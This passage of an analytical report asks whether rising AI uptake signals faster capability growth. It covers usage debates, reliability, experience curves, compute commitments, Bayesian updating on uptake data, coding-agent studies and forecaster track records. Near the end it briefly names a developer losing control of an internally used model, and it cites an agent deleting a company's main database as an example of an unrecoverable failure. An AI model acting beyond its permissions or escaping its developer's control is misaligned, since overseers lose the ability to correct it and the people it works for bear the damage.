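OpenAI acknowledges that these figures compare users with each other rather than with what the models can do. A taxi driver may drive seven times as far as a typical car owner without the owner neglecting the car. ChatGPT users' needs also vary, from answering hard questions at work to finding a recipe. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The features may save time, or people whose work suits AI may use more of them.

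OpenAI has an obvious reason to blame the gap on how people use its models. The paper advertises OpenAI for Countries, a programme that sells governments help with adopting AI. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang more broadly, as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it, and argues that every person, business and country needs computing power. A customer who gets little value from a product might instead conclude that the product isn't good enough.

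In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls talk of a capability gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that plainly meets a need. Only 5% of ChatGPT users pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans doubts that a better model would help someone who can't think of anything to ask it. The problem might be the empty text box, or a chatbot might be the wrong product for the job.

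Evans infers too much from the message count. Someone can send 19 messages a week and stay under 1,000 a year. That could mean daily use, but Evans describes these people as using ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most". The figure also includes people who joined late in the year. Someone who started in October and sent 900 messages by the end of December was sending about ten a day. Evans doesn't sell an AI model, but analysts do earn a living from having distinctive opinions.

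The change in usage after GPT-5 arrived partly supports both OpenAI and Evans. Few people used thinking models until ChatGPT began choosing the model for them. People had been leaving a real capability unused, as OpenAI would expect, and a change to the product raised its use without anyone having to learn a new skill, as Evans would expect. But because the software made the choice, the increase does not show that users needed the extra reasoning or got much from it.

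### What each position predicts

The positions imply different patterns of uptake. The predictions below are inferred from the arguments, since none of these people stated all of them.

| Position | Software and medicine | New and old firms | After a gain in reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Byrnes | Use depends mainly on what models can do in each field | Little difference for the same task | Use rises quickly |
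| Narayanan and Kapoor | Medicine stays slower even where models are good | New firms lead, perhaps by years | Use rises gradually, and last where errors are dangerous |
| Amodei | Trials and approval delay medicine | New firms lead by months | Use rises fast, after firms approve it |
| OpenAI | Use depends on people's skill with AI | Firms that train staff lead | Use lags until people learn what is possible |
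| Evans | Use depends on whether a good product exists | Firms with a clear use lead | Little change for people with no use for a chatbot |

Medicine has delays that AI capability cannot remove. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, so even a perfect drug designed by an AI today would face that delay. Amodei adds that the Covid vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after an effective vaccine became available.

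The evidence from doctors' use of chatbots is less decisive. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for mundane tasks such as transcribing notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Liability and professional rules could explain why so few did. But a mistaken diagnosis is harder to spot than a mistyped note, and the best public models barely improved between March 2023 and early 2024. The one-point rise is therefore roughly what we would expect whether capability was missing or diffusion was slow.

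The gap between new and old firms is better evidence for slow diffusion, because Claude Code is the same product in both. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and an old company's tangled code may be harder for the model to work on. The lag Amodei describes is also only months long, too short to explain why AI has yet to take over most office work. In the Census survey, the largest firms use AI more than the smallest, but a firm with thousands of employees counts as using AI even if only a few of them do.

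The evidence favours Patel on whole jobs and Narayanan and Kapoor on regulated work. Amodei's account fits ordinary business software best, where delays are real and seem to last months or a few years. The evidence from ChatGPT shows that unused capability exists, but not that most people would gain much from using it.

### When reliability counts as a capability

Whether slow uptake shows a missing capability often depends on whether reliability counts as a capability. Narayanan treats reliability separately and divides it into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent succeeds every time at a task it can do. Robustness is whether it copes when its surroundings change slightly. Calibration is whether it can tell when it has failed. Operational safety is whether it avoids unrecoverable failures, such as deleting a company's main database.

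An ordinary accuracy score can hide large differences in consistency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office handles one form of each of 100 kinds every day, and that a person takes ten minutes to complete a form or four minutes to check one. Two agents each score 70% on these forms. The first always completes the same 70 kinds correctly and always fails on the other 30. Once the staff know which are which, they can hand over the 70 and save 700 minutes a day. The second fails at random on 30% of forms, so the staff have to check all 100, which takes 400 minutes, and redo 30, which takes 300. They save only 300 minutes a day.

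If the inconsistent agent could recognise its own mistakes, the staff would need to redo only the forms it flagged, and it would also save 700 minutes. An office that refuses the agent because it can't do this is responding to a real limit, which researchers could find by running the same test repeatedly. So if capability means what a system can do when tested, consistency and calibration are capabilities. However, Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished a consistent agent that scores 70% from an inconsistent one with the same score.

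Narayanan's team measured reliability directly and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points across models released over about two years, while accuracy had risen dramatically. This is some of the best evidence for Patel's conclusion, although it comes from one of the leading proponents of the view that diffusion is slow. Firms that hesitated to let agents work alone may have had a more accurate picture of them than benchmark scores gave.

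Small gains in per-step reliability can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long job. A hypothetical agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time, assuming that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Many firms might therefore start using an agent after what looks like a minor improvement.

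We don't yet have a clean test of how fast use rises after such a gain, because reliability has improved slowly and other things have changed at the same time. The closest case is computer use. Amodei recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had climbed from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter, but he still counted poor reliability as an obstacle to deployment. This fits the idea that customers have a threshold, but it doesn't show how quickly they will act once models pass it.

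However, some of what people call unreliability has causes other than missing capability. A customer's chance of recovering a deleted database depends on its backups as well as on the agent. An agent may also be reliable long before anyone has proved it. Suppose a hospital spends two years testing a diagnostic system. If the system was accurate from the first day, the delay is an adoption lag. If the developer spent that time fixing errors the hospital found, the capability was missing. The hospital's usage figures would be the same in both cases, but its test results would differ.

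## Can today's uptake lead to faster capability growth later?

Today's uptake can lead to faster capability growth later, mainly because customers' money helps pay for the computers that developers use to build better models. This effect can take years, and capability growth can speed up without it. It also doesn't prove the separate claim examined so far, that fast uptake shows models are improving quickly now.

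### Does making more of something improve it?

Economists have long studied a similar question in manufacturing. Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, holds that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, however many units anyone makes. In symbols,

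Wright's law: c = aZ^(−w)

Moore's law: c = be^(−mt)

where c is the cost of one unit, Z is the total number made so far, t is time, a and b are constants, and w and m are how fast costs fall. If Wright's law describes the true cause, extra customers make a product improve sooner. If Moore's law does, they make no difference.

Wright's law and Moore's law can predict the same costs when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Suppose the total number of widgets ever made doubles every two years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20% (invented numbers). Wright's law then predicts that a $100 widget will cost about $33 after ten years. Moore's law, with a yearly fall of 10.6%, predicts the same cost in that year and every year before it. Their predictions differ only if that growth speeds up or slows down. If the total doubled every year instead, Wright's law would predict a cost of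 about $11 after ten years, and Moore's law would still predict $33.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. For each past year, it fitted the laws to the data available by then and checked the forecasts against later costs. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, because total production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. A forecaster can therefore use either, but these records can't show whether buying more of a product makes it improve faster. The improvement may even cause the extra buying, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

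### Factories at war

Wartime production offers a way to separate the two laws, because armies buy tanks when they need them, not when tanks get cheaper. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studied American military production in the Second World War, which rose steeply, levelled off and then dropped.

Lafond and colleagues give Ford's M-20 armoured car as one example. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. High monthly output was therefore not the main reason for the savings. The case still fits both laws, because cumulative production kept growing as time passed. To separate the two effects, they needed many products with different production histories. They estimated how much of each product's fall in cost was associated with growth in its cumulative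 production, and how much with a steady time trend common to all products.

The time trend accounted for 33% of the fall in labour per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60% of the fall in unit costs across more than 500 military products, and 54% of the fall in an index of contract prices. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. If AI followed the same pattern, doubling the growth rate of cumulative use would make improvement about 1.5 times as fast.

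That condition is very uncertain. The effect of experience varied widely between products, and in the contract data it disappeared when each category could have its own time trend. The common trend may also include some effects of the war, such as lessons factories learned from each other.

The more serious problem is that the factories were mostly making fixed designs more cheaply. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright's original study also left out improvements from new designs. The closest equivalent in AI is serving the same model at a lower cost, whereas a more capable model is a new design. Technologies can also improve for years without being sold. The wartime study is therefore good evidence that demand can make a product cheaper, but weak evidence that more chatbot users will make the best models more capable.

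### From a paying customer to a better model

Uptake is more likely to affect the frontier through money. Revenue from customers helps a developer raise more money from investors and suppliers, which it uses to contract for computers. Researchers then use those computers to run experiments and train models, some of which are more capable. Anthropic's filings for its share sale allow rough estimates of the timing of most of these steps.

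The first step, from use to revenue, takes weeks. Business customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic calculates that figure from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026), so a surge in paid use raises it almost at once. Free use doesn't raise revenue in this way. Alibaba's drinks campaign, for example, brought in millions of users but cost money the company could otherwise have spent on chips.

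Investors can respond to revenue growth within months. In late May 2026, during a quarter in which its revenue grew by 144%, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a $900 billion valuation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The timing alone doesn't prove that revenue persuaded investors, since they could also see that the models were improving. A contract with Google is clearer evidence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, though the targets are redacted in the public version. Other suppliers tie their funding to chip deliveries instead.

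The longest delay is usually between signing a contract and having working computers. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in SpaceX's existing data centres for $1.25 billion a month. That capacity builds up in May and June, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). By contrast, Anthropic's April 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom supplies chips from 2027 through 2031, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

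Training, testing and releasing a model then take months more, as they did with GPT-4.

As a rough illustration, a surge of customers would lead to a better public model after about 15 months if it took one month for new use to show up in revenue, three to raise money and sign a contract, two to get access to existing computers, and nine to train and release the model. If training used the last chips from the Google and Broadcom deal, the model would come out more than five years after the contract.

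### Nine hundred billion dollars over two decades

Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than it has earned so far. Its purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, almost all for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The second and third amounts below come from subtracting the published figures.

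| Period | Expected cost ($ billion) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 8% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 42% |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 50% |

The first year's bill would be about 87% of revenue if revenue stayed at $81 billion a year. The bill for the second period averages about $117 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current run-rate revenue. The company says in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

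Some of this capacity may not arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classifies $213.8 billion of the commitments as either dependent on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or open to termination. Almost none of that amount falls before October 2027. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice. Some other contracts require Anthropic to pay even for computers it doesn't use, so a fall in demand could leave it with plenty of machines but too little money to run the rest of the company.

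### What user numbers add

Computing contracts are usually a better guide than user numbers to capability over the next year or so. Developers have already ordered most of the computers they will train on in that period, and data centres take too long to build for a good month of sales to add new ones right away. User numbers become more useful for forecasting later years, because they help show whether a company can afford the capacity it has reserved and sign for more.

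The difference between a company's revenue and what it expected is more informative than the revenue itself. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic must commit to computers years ahead, while their eventual earnings are still uncertain. It plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Revenue growth that matches the plan therefore pays for computers already on order, while growth well above it could lead to additional contracts and perhaps to more research several years later.

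User numbers are a poor substitute for revenue here, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing while their requests still use computing power. Use may also help developers directly by showing them where their models fail. This is AI's closest equivalent to manufacturers learning from production, but it is hard to tell how much it contributes.

The problem with Wright's law also applies here. Revenue, computing and capability have all been growing quickly, so each will seem to predict the others. To separate them, researchers would need a large change in demand, like the one the war caused, that had nothing to do with how good the models were.

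### When customers compete with research

More uptake can slow research at first, because a chip answering a customer's question can't train a model at the same time. A developer with 100 identical machines, for example, might use 30 to serve customers and 70 for research. If demand doubles and the developer serves everyone, only 40 machines remain for research, a cut of 43%. The developer would need another 30 machines to keep all 70 on research.

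So far Anthropic seems to have had room for both research and serving customers. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. That fits Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the whole computing bill and probably covers all research and development spending, not just computing. Revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion, enough to cover both kinds of computing.

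The third quarter was tighter. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), nearly as much as the $5.6 billion it spent on all its computing in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Buying short-term capacity, which is more expensive, can keep a rush of customers from taking computing away from research, but it leaves less money for later.

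Investors can also pay for research before customers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. With that much in reserve, Anthropic need not delay a training run because of a weak quarter. If investors provide money because they expect better models, and those models then attract customers, uptake follows capability growth rather than causing it. Google needs AI customers even less because it has a large advertising business. It also planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

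### Faster research without more customers

Developers also use AI in their own research, which could speed up capability growth without any increase in public uptake. If Anthropic's researchers handed twice as much work to Claude, that would not add to the company's revenue or to the number of firms the Census survey counts as using AI.

Research labour from AI may already be a larger cause of faster progress than revenue is. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), which discusses METR's findings at Anthropic, attributes a roughly twofold speed-up to additional research labour from AI and notes that growth in computing had not accelerated. If that is right, extra money for computers can't explain the speed-up. Anthropic also states in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company has to disclose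 such risks, but the statement could also appeal to investors, so it is weaker evidence than measured progress.

The two routes are partly linked. AI researchers need computers too, and Davidson thinks a shortage of computing for experiments could still slow progress later. If it did, revenue would matter more as AI took over more of the research, because there would be far more ideas than the available computers could test.

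Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing and organisational investment.

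Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that by late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building new models a major factor in both their quality and the faster launch schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. AI's contribution may have grown over those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing help that made each model better without making the trend steeper. The October account is better evidence on the speed of progress because it relies on a measured trend, whereas launches can become more frequent simply because a company releases more versions. DeepMind did not credit its gains to having more users in either account.

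## How much should a forecaster change their mind when uptake jumps?

A forecaster should usually change their mind about AI capability only a little when uptake jumps, because a jump in raw user numbers is seldom much more likely if capability has grown than if it hasn't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that capability growth has sped up, and then a chatbot's user numbers jump. The forecaster judges that a jump had a 60% chance of happening if growth had sped up and a 40% chance if it had not. (The probabilities in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) In 1,000 situations like this one, growth would have sped up in 300, and user numbers would have jumped in 180 of those. User numbers would also have jumped in 280 of the other 700. Growth has therefore sped up in 180 of the 460 cases with a jump, or 39%.

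The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the new odds are 0.64, which is again a 39% chance.

A forecaster should change their mind more when the signal is better controlled. Suppose they know how the same customers, paying the same price, responded to each new model, and the latest model helped them more than any earlier one. If the probability of this result is 0.8 with a speed-up and 0.2 without one, the ratio is 4 and the 30% becomes 63%. The forecaster needs the comparison with earlier models because one better model shows only that capability is growing, not that it is growing faster.

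The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the number of users had not jumped, the forecaster should have lowered their estimate from 30% to 22%. Without the controlled signal, the estimate should have dropped to about 10%.

### Counting one cause four times

Suppose that revenue, the volume of use and orders for chips jump along with user numbers. The forecaster gives each of the four signals a ratio of 1.5 and multiplies them to get about 5.1, which raises the estimate from 30% to 68%. That is a larger rise than the controlled signal justified, although none of the four separates capability from price or publicity.

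Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent once we know whether growth has sped up, but these signals share causes. For example, a successful advertising campaign brings in users, the users send requests, some of them pay, and the developer orders chips to serve them.

For each additional signal, the forecaster should ask how probable it was given the signals already seen. Once user numbers have jumped, a jump in revenue might have a probability of 0.90 with a speed-up and 0.85 without one, a ratio of 1.06. If the same ratio holds for volume and chip orders, all four signals together raise the estimate to 43%, only four points above the estimate from user numbers alone.

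The AI Futures Project faced this problem when it checked the predictions in *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category to avoid counting computing seven times.

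Their next forecast is more open to criticism. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates when AI will be able to replace a leading company's programmers, using time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave basically the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. But all three feed into the same model of AI progress, and Kokotajlo chose the inputs for each. The forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously picked inputs to fit their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Agreement between three separate teams would be much stronger evidence.

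### Writing the forecast down first

Forecasters can best avoid overreacting to uptake by writing down what they expect before the figures arrive. Forecasting capability, release, adoption share and intensity of use separately helps, because a surprise in one often has nothing to do with the others. Here is an invented set of forecasts for one product over the next year.

| Forecast | Expected result |
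|---|---|
| Capability | Best score on a fixed index rises by 15 points |
| Release | Two new models, no price change, no new free plan |
| Adoption share | 8.3% of the market adopts, give or take a point |
| Intensity of use | Existing users give the product 10% more tasks |

The 8.3% comes from the fourth year of the Bass model example, in which the product never changes. The year before, 6.5% of the market adopted. If 8.5% adopt in the fourth year, the number of new users is up 31%, which someone without a forecast might take as a sign of rapid improvement. But 8.5% is only 0.2 percentage points above what the model predicts for an unchanging product.

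To turn the result into an update, the forecaster also needs to say what a speed-up would look like. Suppose it would raise expected adoption to 9.3%, and that forecasting errors follow a bell curve. The likelihood ratio is then

exp(((x − a)² − (x − b)²)/(2s²))

where x is the actual result, a is the forecast without a speed-up, b is the forecast with one, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. With x at 8.5, a at 8.3, b at 9.3 and s at 1, the ratio is 0.74. The estimate falls from 30% to 24%, even though the product had its best year so far.

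If 10.3% of the market adopts instead, the ratio is about 4.5 and the estimate rises to 66%. But that assumes the forecaster can predict adoption to within about one percentage point. If the standard deviation is two points, the same result raises the estimate only to 38%. The larger standard deviation is usually more realistic, because it is hard to predict the rest of an S-curve from early sales.

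Before using the formula, the forecaster should check whether the release forecast was right. If the company unexpectedly launched a free plan, the expected S-curve assumed a product without one, and the forecaster should redo it with the free plan included. Only the part of the jump that the new curve doesn't explain can be evidence about capability. If good tests have already confirmed the capability forecast, even a large surprise in user numbers mostly means that the adoption forecast was wrong.

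A forecaster also benefits from deciding in advance what would count as a surprise, because an unwelcome result is then harder to explain away. For example, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions about AI, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

### Which signals deserve the most weight?

Fixed tests deserve the most weight because prices, advertising and the number of customers cannot change a model's score. But these tests become less useful over time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that one of METR's time-horizon series stops with models released in April 2026, and that the leading models' ranges on Epoch AI's index overlap too much to separate the models easily. When tests can no longer distinguish between models, evidence from use becomes more valuable.

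Usage data are most useful to a forecaster when they show whether the same people give an AI product harder tasks after a model upgrade. Following the same people rules out an influx of new users as the explanation, and task difficulty is a more direct sign of capability than the number of requests. People may still hand over harder work because they have learned to trust the product or because their employer has trained them.

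Revenue at a constant price comes next. It shows that somebody found the product worth paying for, but it also rises when a company hires more salespeople or gets enough chips to serve customers it had been turning away. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point increase on the ECI. Its forecasters use this relationship to predict revenue from capability, but warn that it leaves out other causes, such as profit margins and how much computing power goes to customers.

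The same rule works badly in reverse, for inferring capability from revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which would imply a gain of about 16 points (15 × log₁₀ 12). But METR's trend for Anthropic's models in 2026 was about 29 points a year, on Anthropic's own version of the index.

User counts come last, since a free trial or a button in a popular app can raise them without anyone finding the product useful.

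Counts of finished work are also weak signals of capability, though they matter a lot for the economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that the gains from AI coding tools shrink between writing code and releasing software, because people still have to do other parts of the work. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps did not rise.

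### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Both were much better at programming than their predecessors, which makes that winter a good test of whether people give AI harder tasks when better models come out.

The company behind the code editor Cursor and an economist from the University of Chicago studied developers at 500 of the company's customers from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages with simple requests rose by 22%, and those with complex requests rose by 68%. Developers at first gave the new models more of the same work, then moved on to harder tasks after four to six weeks.

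This is moderate evidence that the models had improved, and better evidence than the 44% rise alone. It isn't evidence that they were improving faster than before, because there is no similar figure for earlier upgrades. The timing also makes the growth in complex requests a little harder to attribute to Opus 4.5. Most of it came in the last six weeks of the study, about two months or more after Opus 4.5 came out, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. Cursor also sells access to these models, so it benefits if people believe that better AI leads to more use.

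Data from Claude Code show how new users can distort such a measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the agent worked before stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn to over 45 minutes in January. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious projects were partly responsible. It then fell somewhat, although the models had not become worse. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to supervise the agent more closely.

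OpenAI's figures for its own coding agent, Codex, show a sharper rise. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task people gave it. The share of individual users who sent at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For tasks of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

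People who send more requests have more chances to include a hard one, so volume could explain part of this rise. Calculating from the published shares, and assuming all users were alike, requests per person would have to rise about 14-fold to explain the change in eight-hour tasks but only about 2.8-fold for one-hour tasks. No single increase fits both, so the mix of tasks probably got harder. But the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so most of the people in the May figure were not in the December one. OpenAI also launched desktop apps and opened Codex to free users during those months.

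Codex use inside OpenAI shows how much uptake can change among people who have the same models. In January 2026, Codex already produced more than half of the engineers' AI-generated text, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. In the spring, Codex's share in departments like these rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month. Johnston and colleagues note that the company was running training sessions at the time.

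### A model that disappeared for 19 days

A US export-control directive created a cleaner natural experiment later in 2026. On 12 June it cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5, three days after the model's release, and access returned on 1 July. Most of the model's users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 percentage points lower on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 throughout.

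The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) merged within a week. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. After five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, it changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Signs of harder tasks, such as longer descriptions or more files, did not increase after these upgrades either.

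The merge rate is nearly useless for detecting a capability gain of this size. In the week before an upgrade, developers were already getting 94.5% of their changes accepted, and in a sample from the suspension study the author had personally approved 95% of the merges. This leaves little room for a better model to raise the rate, so a forecaster who sees flat merge rates should hardly lower their estimate of capability growth.

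The flat signs of difficulty are more of a challenge to the ranking above, which puts task difficulty second. Timing may be part of the explanation. Hua compared the week before each upgrade with the week after, while Cursor's customers took four to six weeks to try harder tasks. A forecaster should probably wait a couple of months before using this signal, although that also gives price changes, training courses and other new models time to affect the result.

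The suspension also shows how unstable a single model's user count can be. Fable 5 accounted for 82% of these developers' labelled pull requests in its first three days and 27% in the two weeks after it returned. The first figure was bound to be high because Hua selected people who used the model in those three days. Even so, a chart of its users would have suggested a serious decline, although the model still scored higher than the alternative.

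### How well have forecasters done?

If capability largely determined uptake, people who predicted capability well should also have predicted revenue well. We can check this with a survey by the website AI Digest (2025). Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the final results.

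| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts of test results were fairly good overall, though two results were well above expectations and one was lower. Revenue was nearly double the forecast. Anyone who took the extra $14 billion as evidence of a large surprise in capability would have been mostly wrong.

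Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting point. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but by the end of 2024 it was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. Cotra's forecasts, discussed in a post on Planned Obsolescence, were somewhat too high for the tests and much too low for revenue.

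However, the test forecasts look more accurate than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. That score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later could take it into account.

Forecasters did much worse in an earlier tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with excellent records in past contests) gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks. They gave only 2.3% to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Experts in the field did better, giving 24.6% and 8.6%. Anyone who used the superforecasters' numbers as a baseline would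 have mistaken nearly every new result for a speed-up, because the baseline was too low. Before concluding that growth has sped up, a forecaster should check that the result is above the measured trend as well as their own expectations.

*AI 2027* is another case where revenue and test scores support different conclusions about progress. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would be $18 billion at the end of 2025, and the company reached about $20 billion. A forecaster who looked only at revenue would have concluded that AI was slightly ahead of the scenario, when the overall pace was about 65% of what it described.

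By August 2026 the forecasters had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The pace may have increased, but they had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow. One would have to grade the same predictions on both dates to tell how much the pace itself changed.

### When businesses already expected the growth

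The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which provides a forecast of the adoption share. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms expected to at the start of 2025, and that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. Use was growing by more than 50% a year at the time, but firms had expected this growth, so it should have changed few minds about AI capability.

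Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* that AI use at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then faster, and lately at about the expected rate. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

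The typical error is still large compared with the changes a forecaster wants to explain. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of up to two percentage points, with large differences between industries, while measured use rose by about four points every six months in 2026. A result one point above firms' plans is therefore well within the usual error. The Census Bureau also reworded its question in November 2025, which makes any comparison across that date useless.

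Firms in finance and professional services underestimated how much their use of AI would grow between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The timing fits the arrival of better models that winter. It also fits Melas-Kyriazi's suggested explanation for heavier use in finance, that when one firm gains a trading edge from AI, its competitors feel they have to follow.

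## Which signals should regulators and other overseers act on?

Overseers should act on capability signals for dangers that exist as soon as a developer has trained a model, and on uptake signals for dangers that grow with the number of users. A regulator who gives user numbers too much weight may put legal duties on the wrong companies, or on the right companies too late.

### Dangers without users and dangers with millions

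A model can be dangerous before it has any customers. Thieves could copy it from the developer's computers, a few employees or trusted partners could misuse it, or the developer could lose control of it while using it internally. In all these cases the adoption share is zero, however capable the model is.

Other harms arise only when a model has many users. People may come to depend on one chatbot, the same mistake may reach millions of them, and employers may cut jobs. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the example of political bias. A chat assistant that leans slightly towards one view has little effect on any one person, but it could influence public debate if much of a country uses it. This could happen even if the model is not near the frontier.

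Röttger and colleagues think the harms from wide use of AI are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think the harms from wide use are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are.

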